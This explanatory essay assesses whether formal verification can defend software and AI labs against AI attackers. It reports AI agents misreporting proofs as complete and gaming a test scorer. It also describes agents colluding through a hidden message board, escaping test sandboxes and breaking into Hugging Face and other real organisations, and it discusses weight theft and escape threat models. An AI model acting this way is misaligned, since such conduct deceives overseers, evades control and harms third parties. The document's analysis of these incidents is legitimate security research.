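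Wei Dai, a programmer who wrote a widely used cryptographic library, raised this kind of problem in an August 2024 exchange with Omohundro about provably safe AI. In cryptography, "provable security" usually means a proof that anyone who could break a scheme using the kinds of attack the proof covers could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. Dai said that even after decades of research, such proofs often turn out to be wrong or to use a poor definition of security. He expected that a safety proof for an advanced AI would be much more error-prone, and that researchers would not have decades to refine the definitions. He added that his experience in the field was more than ten years old.

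Omohundro replied that AI attackers will exploit any defence whose rules are not formal and proven robust, so researchers should start defining the classes of attack now. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't address Dai's point about how long good definitions take.

Machine checking helps with one of Dai's two worries, mistakes in proofs, because cryptographers have mostly written their proofs by hand and a checker would catch many of the errors. It doesn't help with the other, bad definitions. How much bad definitions matter for narrow guarantees depends on the property being proved. Programmers have agreed for decades on what a buffer overflow is, so a proof that a program has none is unlikely to fail because someone misunderstood the term. A definition of which DNA sequences are dangerous would be much closer to the cases Dai had in mind.

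### Checkers that accept false proofs

The remaining danger is that people believe a false theorem. One lemma in libcrux stated that a function that reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, only returns results that fit in a single bit. A checker would have rejected this, but Cryspen's build system skipped slow proofs by default and accepted their conclusions, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that switched the checking on. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified. On the day these findings came out, Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be re-verified before any change to the company's repositories is merged, which is hard to reconcile with those settings.

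A company can fix this by running its checker every time, as the gatekeeper workflow would require. Mistakes in how people set up the verification are harder to fix. VRASED is a verified design that lets a small device show a remote party which software it is running, much as a provable contract would need. *Cerisier* (2026) notes that other researchers later found several errors in how VRASED's designers had verified it.

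Even the proof checker may contain bugs. Lean relies on a relatively small program called a kernel (unrelated to operating-system kernels like seL4) to decide whether each proof is valid. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as proved, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and the flaw did not affect the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

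A few days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The proof was bogus, but both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Lean's kernel failed to inspect an expression that an old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. According to the Lean release notes, the Lean bug could be exploited even under the recommended procedure for checking potentially dishonest proofs.

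A gatekeeper would have to withstand forged proofs like this one. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report, and the nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier. The developers still recommend using independent checkers, because a forger has to find a bug in each one. But *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as expecting more such cases because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

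In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another false proof that appeared with Lean's usual marks of approval. The security firm found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. This time the kernel's logic was sound, and the problem was in a low-level function for handling text. The 350-line Python checker that Tegmark mentions would give an attacker much less code to exploit, although it still depends on Python and the computer it runs on.

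### What a stronger attacker would change

No one reported an exploitable flaw in any of these cases in code that a working checker had compared with a correct specification. This is good evidence that verification does what its advocates claim for the properties it covers. The faults were mostly in a small amount of surrounding code, in the specifications and in the tools, which helps both defenders and attackers decide where to look.

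How serious a fault in unverified code is depends on how engineers arrange the system. In the second phase of HACMS, the red team fully controlled the unverified software but gained nothing beyond it. In lean-zip, a bad file could reach the unverified archive reader directly and crash the program. Verifying the parts that separate components may therefore be worth more than verifying a larger number of components that an attacker can bypass. An attacker with a stolen password can still get in without exploiting a flaw in either.

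The HACMS results are weak evidence of how such systems would fare against an advanced AI. The red team failed in three tests, one on the quadcopter in the first phase and one on each of the two aircraft in the second. A similar team with a 63 per cent chance of success in each test would fail all three about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three failures can't rule out a fairly high chance of success. This calculation also assumes that the tests were independent, but they involved related systems and the same programme.

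More tests with similar teams would narrow that range but wouldn't show what a better attacker could do. A proof also covers messages from a superhuman AI, but six weeks of failed human attacks do not make the proof's assumptions safer. DARPA told its red team not to attack the hardware, and an AI trying to escape or do harm would not be bound by that rule. It might look for a processor fault, a timing channel or a bug in the checker, and thousands of copies could search at once for months.

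AI systems have already made this kind of search easier. The lean-zip researcher needed one agent and a weekend to find a memory error in the runtime of every version of Lean to date. HACMS gave its red team the source code, but Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model can devise attacks on programs without seeing theirs. At the time of that report, over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with the model were still unpatched.

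Defenders have less to search when the trusted base is small, and they can find bugs by trying to write a proof. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the company's proofs about the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed, although the company is describing its own work. A better test than HACMS would let the strongest available models attack a verified system for months, with the hardware, the configuration and the proof checker all in scope. Even that test would not show how well the same assumptions would hold up against the next generation of models.

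## Can verification spread fast enough to matter?

seL4 and the HACMS aircraft show what verification can do for small systems. At seL4's pace of about 20 person-years for 10,000 lines, a program with a million lines would take 2,000 person-years. Attackers face no such cost. According to ARIA, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. Narrow guarantees will do little against AI attackers unless proofs become far cheaper and owners install the proved software in time.

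### Proofs written by AI

Proofs are already becoming easier to produce. Between 2019 and 2026, most AI systems that researchers tested on Coq, a widely used proof checker now called Rocq, proved 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems they tried. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) report in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that a general programming agent proved every theorem they gave it.

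Their main target was Iris, a collection of theorems that engineers use to verify programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the proofs of 4,257 theorems and kept the statements. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, then wrote new proofs. Whenever Coq rejected an attempt, a script sent the agent the failing step and the remaining goal, and the agent could try again up to 30 times. The script also stopped it from assuming the theorem. The agent succeeded at the first attempt on 79 per cent of the theorems and never ran out of attempts. The run took about 380 hours, or a little over five minutes per theorem.

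This is easier than verifying a new program, because Iris's developers had already chosen the definitions and divided the theory into steps they knew to be true. Their proofs are also public, so the model may have been trained on them. Kan and colleagues say the new proofs differ from the old ones except where a proof is trivial. The agent also proved 72 theorems that nobody had proved in Lean, although people had proved closely related ones in Coq.

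In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small, previously unverified teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including building a framework for the proofs. If both of them worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's proofs. The comparison is rough because the kernels and theorems differ.

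The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, no matter how the processor's cores interleave their work. The theorem also covers power failures at any moment. It applies to the kernel's machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But it doesn't show that the system will ever print anything. It also doesn't show that one program cannot learn another's secrets, though the developers of seL4 did prove a property of this kind for their kernel.

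The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of code. Nobody needs to read it, because Rocq checks it. But two operating-systems researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, still did a lot of the thinking, and few companies could spare two such people for this work. The pair planned the proof's structure in detail, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper.

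The human effort was much smaller in Philipp (2026), *The Prover Is the Judge*. Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, had agents write and verify encryption and networking software in SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools. FrodoKEM, an encryption method, took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less work than verification by hand, but he calls this single comparison illustrative. FrodoKEM and two other modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI model fees. For most of the software, the agents proved that it has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but not that it computes the right result.

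The people who built these systems also chose the targets. Results on benchmarks are more mixed. In one benchmark cited by ARIA, from Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025), off-the-shelf models had to write both a program and a proof for 12,504 specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in a verification tool for Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Newer systems do better on some other Lean tests. The prover in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) solved up to 100 per cent of the problems on two of five benchmarks, and cost up to 31 per cent less than its strongest competitor.

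Some owners of sensitive code cannot send it to an AI company and need a model that runs on their own computers. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes one with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model proved 341 of 660 important theorems about seL4. Kan and colleagues tried Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, on 40 of the Iris theorems with short proofs. Kimi proved all 40 but took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. Elsewhere in the library, it often failed when a proof was longer than 50 lines.

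### Who writes the specification?

In most of these projects, people supplied the statements to prove. As AI takes over the proofs, supplying those statements becomes a larger share of the remaining work. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues in *Intent Formalization* that the central bottleneck is determining whether a specification is right. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. They may want 1, 2, 3, 4, or they may want 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number removed entirely. An AI can write a correct program and a valid proof for either meaning, but only the person who asked can say which they meant.

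Software can make the question easier to answer. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and has the user pick the correct one. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. Lahiri also suggests testing a specification on examples before anyone writes a program. It should accept a correct output and reject a corrupted version of that output. Most of this evidence comes from small, self-contained functions. Lahiri asks what a specification would mean for a machine-learning pipeline, or for code that reacts to events arriving in no fixed order.

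AI can also draft specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.62 per program, and contrasts this with an earlier project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying one parser for security certificates. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 150 of 188 AI-written specifications were logically equivalent to the reference versions, and three contradicted the problem description. Three errors in 188 may be tolerable in a programming exercise, but in a large system with thousands of specifications, the same rate would leave dozens of wrong ones, each with a valid proof that the code satisfies it.

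Writing the proof doesn't reliably reveal such errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 81 programming tasks whose formal specifications misstated what people wanted. During the proof stage, Claude flagged the flaw in 44 of them, but in 34 it produced a verified program without objecting. It did worst when the flaw made the specification too weak, producing verified programs for 13 of 17 such tasks. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) gives the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list but returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The program passes verification because its specification accepts any number that isn't negative.

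Philipp's agents made similar mistakes in security software. One agent swapped two of the values from which SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, derives its encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had specified the order of the values. When Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, the standard implementation, the connection seemed to open normally, but the first encrypted packet failed. Another agent could not finish a proof, so it instructed the prover to assume the missing steps and reported success. After Philipp banned that instruction, the agent began marking sections of code as exempt from proof. He can't ban these exemptions too, because some code, such as the part that communicates with the network, legitimately needs them.

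### ARIA's eight-week sprints

ARIA accepts that a specification may omit something, and its £20 million call for proposals in May 2026 includes funding for a red team to look for omissions. The work is divided into eight-week sprints. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and the red team, which can watch the whole process, then has one week to break it. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and choose their next target. ARIA expected to pay each building team £2.5 million to £3.5 million and suggested a computing budget of up to £200,000 per sprint. Projects that started in September 2026 could complete about eight sprints before the funding ends in November 2027.

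A week is short compared with the six weeks that DARPA's red team had in each phase of HACMS. But ARIA's attackers will be able to use AI, and they will see a range of targets instead of the same few vehicles. The teams are supposed to attempt something more ambitious each time, so the sprints could show how quickly the size of systems that can be verified is growing. They will be less informative about what an attacker could do with a year to work on one system.

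ARIA's funding page listed no red-team results as of November 2026, when the earliest sprints would only just have ended. ARIA says the ultimate test is whether operators adopt the components, which will take longer to find out.

### What proof adds to cheaper defences

Defenders can use AI to find bugs in old code today, without waiting for proofs, writing a specification or rewriting anything. But owners already have a backlog of known patches they haven't installed, as Ammann notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, and faster discovery adds to it. A published patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

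Another option is a memory-safe language. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could corrupt memory, so developers who write new code in Rust get much of the benefit of a proof without writing one. They don't need a new specification either, because a language's designers can build in a rule such as "no buffer overflows" once for everyone. This removes much of the case for proving memory safety program by program.

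Proof can still fill gaps that the language leaves. Rust's standard library contains sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relies on the programmer to follow the rules. The RustBelt project proved that parts of the library use such code safely, and the agent that Kan and colleagues tested found new proofs for 217 of RustBelt's theorems. Rust also stops a program that tries to read past the end of a list. That keeps an intruder out, but an attacker may be able to trigger the stop and shut down a controller. Philipp's proofs rule out these stops by showing that the program never makes the faulty read.

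Proof contributes more when the danger isn't a memory error. No general-purpose language has a built-in rule for which messages a waterworks should accept from the internet, or which files a particular program should be able to change. Engineers can state such rules for a small component and prove that it follows them. For example, the xv6 theorem implies that an unknown program running in the system's sandbox can modify files only through those its parent program has already opened for it, a guarantee that a Rust compiler wouldn't establish.

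An owner with a limited budget would probably do best to search old code for bugs, write new code in a safe language, and reserve proofs for components that keep other programs apart or that thousands of systems share. Ammann's similar list includes shared components such as operating systems, browsers and compilers. It also includes proof checkers, since people will rely on them more as AI produces more proofs.

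### Equipment that nobody can easily switch off

A phone can install a verified component overnight, but a water company may have to wait for scheduled maintenance because it can't shut off the supply whenever new verified software is ready. Suppose pump controllers last 20 years and companies replace the same number every year. Even if every new controller were verified starting tomorrow, three quarters of the controllers in use five years from now would still be unverified.

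Old equipment is also harder to verify. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an official mathematical description of their processor, RISC-V, though their proof exposed an error in that description. ARIA says that manufacturers typically describe a processor's instructions only in prose, over hundreds of pages, and two manufacturers may read the same passage differently. Before proving anything about the machine code in an old controller, engineers would have to write the missing mathematical description and check that the chip behaves as described.

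Advocates like add-on devices such as ARIA's proposed firewall because one team can verify the device and many operators can install it. The firewall won't stop traffic that bypasses it through a forgotten modem, so somebody still has to find out how each plant connects to the outside world.

Ammann compares the task with preparations for the year 2000, when teams around the world repaired programs that stored years as two digits. Those teams knew what the fault was and when it would take effect. She concedes that AI attacks have no known date, which makes it harder to persuade a utility to pay early. In 2024, Omohundro expected the large changes to happen only after AI had caused disasters.

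That year, he and Ben Goldhaber imagined a hopeful scenario in which developers adapted Meta's Llama 4 model in 2025 to write verified software, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappeared. Other models have since become good at writing verified software, but the vulnerabilities have not disappeared. The backlog of unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found suggests that installing software is now slower than writing it. Proofs might keep pace with attackers in new software that updates itself. They probably won't in power and water systems within the next few years, except through protective devices added to old networks.

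### From software to physical devices

Tegmark and Omohundro also want guarantees about machines, such as locks, sensors and drones. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof applies to symbols and rules, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for the physical world. Even with complete rules, he argued, engineers could not collect accurate enough data about a system's starting state to derive a strong guarantee. When structural engineers model a bridge, for example, they estimate how likely it is to fail rather than prove that it won't.

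Dickson's example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, for which NASA's engineers used a verification tool to check that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. They proved nothing about the landing, which could still have failed because of a broken transistor or a gust of wind. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for about 20 per cent of the risk. If perfect software had removed only that share, the failure rate would have dropped from 50 to 40 per cent.

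Omohundro answers that engineers can bound a physical system instead of predicting it, as with the pump. But the calculated limits can be much too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval into halves and treating each separately narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5. More pieces give a tighter range, but the work grows quickly when there are several variables. With six variables and ten pieces for each, there are a million combinations to check. Omohundro expects AI to find cleverer proofs that avoid most of this work.

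He also accepts that an attacker can change the facts a model relies on. Engineers know how much a steel beam bends under a load, but their figures are wrong if someone has tampered with the steel at the factory. A model used against hostile AI would therefore have to cover the ways its own assumptions might fail, which would make it larger and harder to check.

Ammann replied with the narrower claim of January 2025, which covers only well-understood systems. This answers part of Dickson's point about data when combined with ARIA's earlier exclusion of systems sensitive to tiny differences in their starting conditions. The pump's controller, for example, doesn't need the exact state of the water. The thesis ARIA published in 2026 adds monitors that compare measurements with the model while the system is running and warn people when the two disagree. A warning can come too late, though, and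 the monitor can be wrong if a gauge gives a false reading.

After these concessions, Dickson and Ammann disagree more about how many dangerous systems are simple enough to have a proof than about what a proof can do. The HyPLC water tank supports both of them. Engineers proved that the tank would not overflow under their model, but the real plant sometimes departed from its expected behaviour. Dickson is right that such a guarantee is conditional, but it can still be useful if people can check the conditions.

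Goldhaber and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have a small bet on the same disagreement. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed designing a mechanical lock and proving that nobody could pick it. Omohundro suggested separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, because lock-pickers learn the correct pattern by feeling how the two interact. Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubted that this would work. He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would attempt the project by the end of 2026, or that it would fail in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. Goldhaber accepted. They agreed that the project would count only if someone made at least three consistent copies of the lock, and they arranged for a neutral party to settle disputes.

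The definition of picking caused problems immediately, when one reader asked whether it would include an electronic key that senses pressure and changes its own shape. Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months, but he did not concede. At odds of 10 to 1, he needs a chance of about 9 per cent to break even (1/11 ≈ 0.09). If he loses because nobody tried to build the lock, the result will be better evidence of how little work has gone into provable hardware than of whether such a lock is possible.

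## How much of a cyber catastrophe would correct software prevent?

Even if owners installed verified software in the most important power grids, water systems and data centres, how much this reduced the risk of catastrophe would depend on how much harm a cyberattack can do and how often attackers need a software flaw to do it.

### How bad could an attack be?

The best-documented attacks on power grids took place in Ukraine, and Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for them. In December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off some 225,000 customers. Engineers switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone.

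NotPetya, a destructive program that the same agency released in June 2017, did far more damage. It started in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and lost up to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of that year's world output.

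Larger losses have so far appeared only in scenarios. In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined malware that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. They estimated the cost at $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most severe version. In 2023, Lloyd's estimated that a major attack on a financial payments system could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, less than 1 per cent of world output in that time. Insurers write these scenarios to test their own finances, so they cover financial losses more fully than deaths. A natural disaster is a better guide to deaths. A winter storm in February 2021 cut power to more than four million Texan homes, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths.

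All of these would be disasters, but none would be a catastrophe, meaning harm from which whole societies might not recover. An attack would come closer if it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace, such as large transformers, in several countries at once. Water, fuel and communications would then fail while repair crews needed them. No recorded attack has come near this. The Ukrainian attacks took skilled teams months to prepare, but many copies of a capable AI might prepare dozens of such attacks at the same time.

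### Stolen weights and escaped systems

A break-in at an AI company could be more dangerous than a blackout, because the intruder could steal a model's weights. These are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough suitable computers can run it. A thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. The harm depends on what the model can do. Losing a model that can only write emails would mostly hurt the company, but a stolen model that can plan attacks on power grids or help make a pathogen could later be used to cause a catastrophe.

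Weights are also unusually easy to protect with a narrow guarantee, because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If a verified device lets at most one gigabyte a day leave the computers that hold the weights, copying them all out takes at least 1,000 days, however skilled the thief is. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. But a model has to send answers to its users. If ten million people each receive ten kilobytes a day, the service sends out 100 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could use all of that traffic would need only ten days. Developers therefore have to keep the weights on machines with much lower limits than the service as a whole.

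The limit also doesn't stop a thief who carries out a disk or bribes the engineer who sets the limit. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and physical break-ins as well as software flaws. Some imitators don't need the weights. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report by a security company that Google owns, describes "distillation attacks", which extract a model's reasoning and specialised training. An imitator can do this by asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but no proof about the developer's network prevents this kind of copying.

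An AI system could also escape by itself. A full escape would require it to copy its weights to computers that its operators don't control and keep running there. Leaving a test environment is a smaller step, because the operators can still switch off the machines it runs on. METR, which evaluates AI systems, assessed the most capable internal models of four developers in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations inside those companies but couldn't have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down.

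The theft of AI model weights and the escape of AI systems are the best reasons to think software security matters for catastrophic risk. Both concern a few wealthy companies, so the slow replacement of old equipment, which limits verification in water and power systems, is less of an obstacle here.

### How intruders get in

In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the American telecoms company Verizon reports that 31 per cent of data breaches began with an exploited software flaw. Flaws overtook stolen credentials, such as passwords, for the first time in the study's 19 years. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) puts stolen credentials at 13 per cent. The previous year's figure for flaws was 20 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

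Verizon pools its own cases with those of police forces, security firms and others. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person has definitely obtained data, so the 31 per cent would not include an attack that shut down a substation but took no data. The comparable chart in the 2025 edition also left out breaches caused by employees' errors, which would include many cases of misconfigured servers.

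Mandiant counts only cases that its own staff investigated and in which they could tell how the intruder first got in. Exploits were the most common way in during 2025, at 32 per cent. According to SecurityWeek, their share was much smaller in cases involving cloud services, because criminals often telephoned employees and talked them into giving access.

| First way in | All Mandiant investigations | Cloud cases |
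|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing (deception by phone) | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Malicious insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Access through another company | 5% | 17% |

In another 10 per cent of all Mandiant investigations, a different group had broken in earlier and left or handed over a way in. Some of those earlier break-ins presumably used flaws too, so the 32 per cent may be too low. That figure includes only flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Mandiant has no separate category for misconfiguration, so a database that somebody left open to the internet would have to go under another heading.

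Taken at face value, the two studies suggest that perfect software would remove the entry point for about a third of intrusions. Removing those would take more than proofs of memory safety. The most frequently exploited flaws in Mandiant's cases included one in SAP's business software that let strangers upload files without permission and one in Oracle's software that failed to check who was making a request. A program with no memory errors can still contain both flaws. To rule them out, engineers would have needed to specify who may do what and prove that the program enforces those rules.

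Such a proof wouldn't have helped against one group in Mandiant's report, which calls company help desks, pretends to be an employee and asks for a password reset. The help desk is allowed to reset passwords, so the software works as specified. Companies can make this harder by giving staff physical security keys, which have no password to pass on, but a caller may still persuade the help desk to register a new key.

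Counting only how intruders first get in can also make verification look less useful than it is. An intruder who has tricked one employee usually has to get from that employee's computer to something more valuable. A verified barrier like the one on the HACMS aircraft can block that second step. This limits the damage from a deceptive phone call that no proof could prevent, as long as the employee doesn't have access to both sides of the barrier.

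### Why ordinary crime may mislead

Most of these intruders wanted money or secrets. Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* classes 41 per cent of the groups it observed in 2025 as financially motivated and 16 per cent as spies. A criminal can give up on a well-defended company and rob another, so criminals' methods show what works on the easiest victims. An attacker who wants to disable a particular grid or steal a particular model can't switch victims so easily, and may spend months looking for an unknown flaw.

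The records also miss intrusions that nobody has noticed. Intruders in Mandiant's cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. A group waiting inside a power company for a war to start may not be in the data.

Past attacks by governments don't show a clear pattern either. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. The intruders in Ukraine in 2015 didn't need a software flaw to get in. Employees opened infected email attachments and allowed them to run, and the intruders then collected passwords and opened the breakers through the operators' own control software. NotPetya arrived in an update that customers had good reason to trust, then spread both through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched and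 with passwords it found on infected machines. A company that had installed the patch on nearly all its computers could still lose them if one unpatched machine held an administrator's password.

It isn't clear whether software flaws matter more or less in the worst attacks than in ordinary crime. Attackers should be more likely to exploit software flaws when a target is difficult and has few careless users. But even a government with plenty of expertise will use a stolen password if that is enough to get in.

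AI may also change the proportions, since it finds flaws faster than people do and can write convincing messages to thousands of employees. The two studies offer little evidence on this. Verizon notes that its 2025 data predate the latest frontier models, and Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploited flaws more on slow patching than on AI. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the median time owners take to install a patch has risen by almost two weeks, from 32 days the previous year.

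### The agents that entered Hugging Face

The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems show more directly what AI attackers do, and the largest involved OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents based mainly on an unreleased research model were taking a test of hacking skill in July. Each was supposed to work alone in an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents could fetch software only from an internal server, which was connected to the internet.

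From May onwards, agents in earlier training runs had been leaving notes for one another on that server. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write files. Agents later found flaws in the server's software and used them to reach the internet. In July, while looking for answers to the test, they found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in public, and combined these with previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

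METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and spent days trying to make the test's scorer accept their cheating. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the first signs of trouble in May.

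This case supports advocates of verification more than any other in 2026. The agents needed software flaws both to leave the test environment and to take over Hugging Face's servers, and patching did not keep up with them. On 5 and 6 July, after agents overloaded the internal server, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and it restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got back onto the internet through a separate flaw in the same software. A proof that the server could fetch approved packages and send nothing else would have ruled out both flaws, and any others of that kind, in advance.

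At Hugging Face, a verified barrier could have separated the programs that read strangers' files from the company's credentials. The agents might still have crashed those programs, but they would have gained much less from them.

Correct software alone would not have prevented the message board, because the server was doing what its settings allowed. OpenAI would also have had to specify that agents in separate tests must not exchange information. seL4 can enforce such a rule between partitions, but a server that lets everyone write to a shared folder breaks it, and no proof could help until OpenAI changed the permissions. A proof also could not have withdrawn the credentials that Hugging Face's users had posted in public.

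People also had several chances to stop the agents without proving any software correct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. An alert on 27 June led staff to the same activity, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

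The agents' motives were also part of the problem. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that running its models with the instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. These simpler measures would probably have been enough in July. They are less reliable against someone who wants an attack, who can leave out the instructions and the monitor. The barrier around the server would work the same way whatever the agents or their users wanted.

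The agents never fully escaped. They later gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI could still shut down the tests and restrict access to the model's weights. Its August account doesn't describe any agent copying weights to an outside computer. A more capable model with the same access might have tried, so the incident is more alarming than the modest amount of stolen data suggests.

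OpenAI says in its technical report that establishing guarantees once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and human error keeps opening new gaps. It recommends several independent barriers, and AI agents that constantly try to break the properties its systems are supposed to have. In a verified system, following this advice would mean checking the proof's assumptions every time somebody changes a setting.

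### An open connection at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had entered the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models were solving hacking exercises against fictional companies and had been told they had no internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

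In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

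This did not require a flaw in the test environment's software. A verified firewall would have blocked the connection if Irregular had installed one and set it to refuse all traffic, but an ordinary firewall with the same settings would probably have done so too. Correct software would have helped the outside organisations somewhat more. The models got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login, but one model also used a well-known flaw in how a program handles database requests, which developers can rule out.

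Formal methods can also check configuration settings. An engineer specifies that no path may lead from the test machines to the internet, and a tool checks every path that the network's configuration permits. Amazon's cloud service already sells such tools. This check might have caught the mistake in seconds, but only if the person running it had known that the machines were supposed to be offline. If Irregular believed that internet access was part of the arrangement, a check against its own specification would have passed. The two companies would have discovered the disagreement only by comparing specifications.

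### Exposed passwords and missing details

Later reports also describe credentials that people had left exposed. In October 2026, India's computer emergency agency, Cert-In, said that several AI developers had told it about agents that reached Indian organisations while exceeding their assigned tasks. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, the agents used credentials found in public code and application settings, as well as cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. One enterprise had stored important passwords as plain text. None of the organisations had noticed the intrusions. Correct software would have done little to protect them, because the agents used valid credentials and permissions that people had granted.

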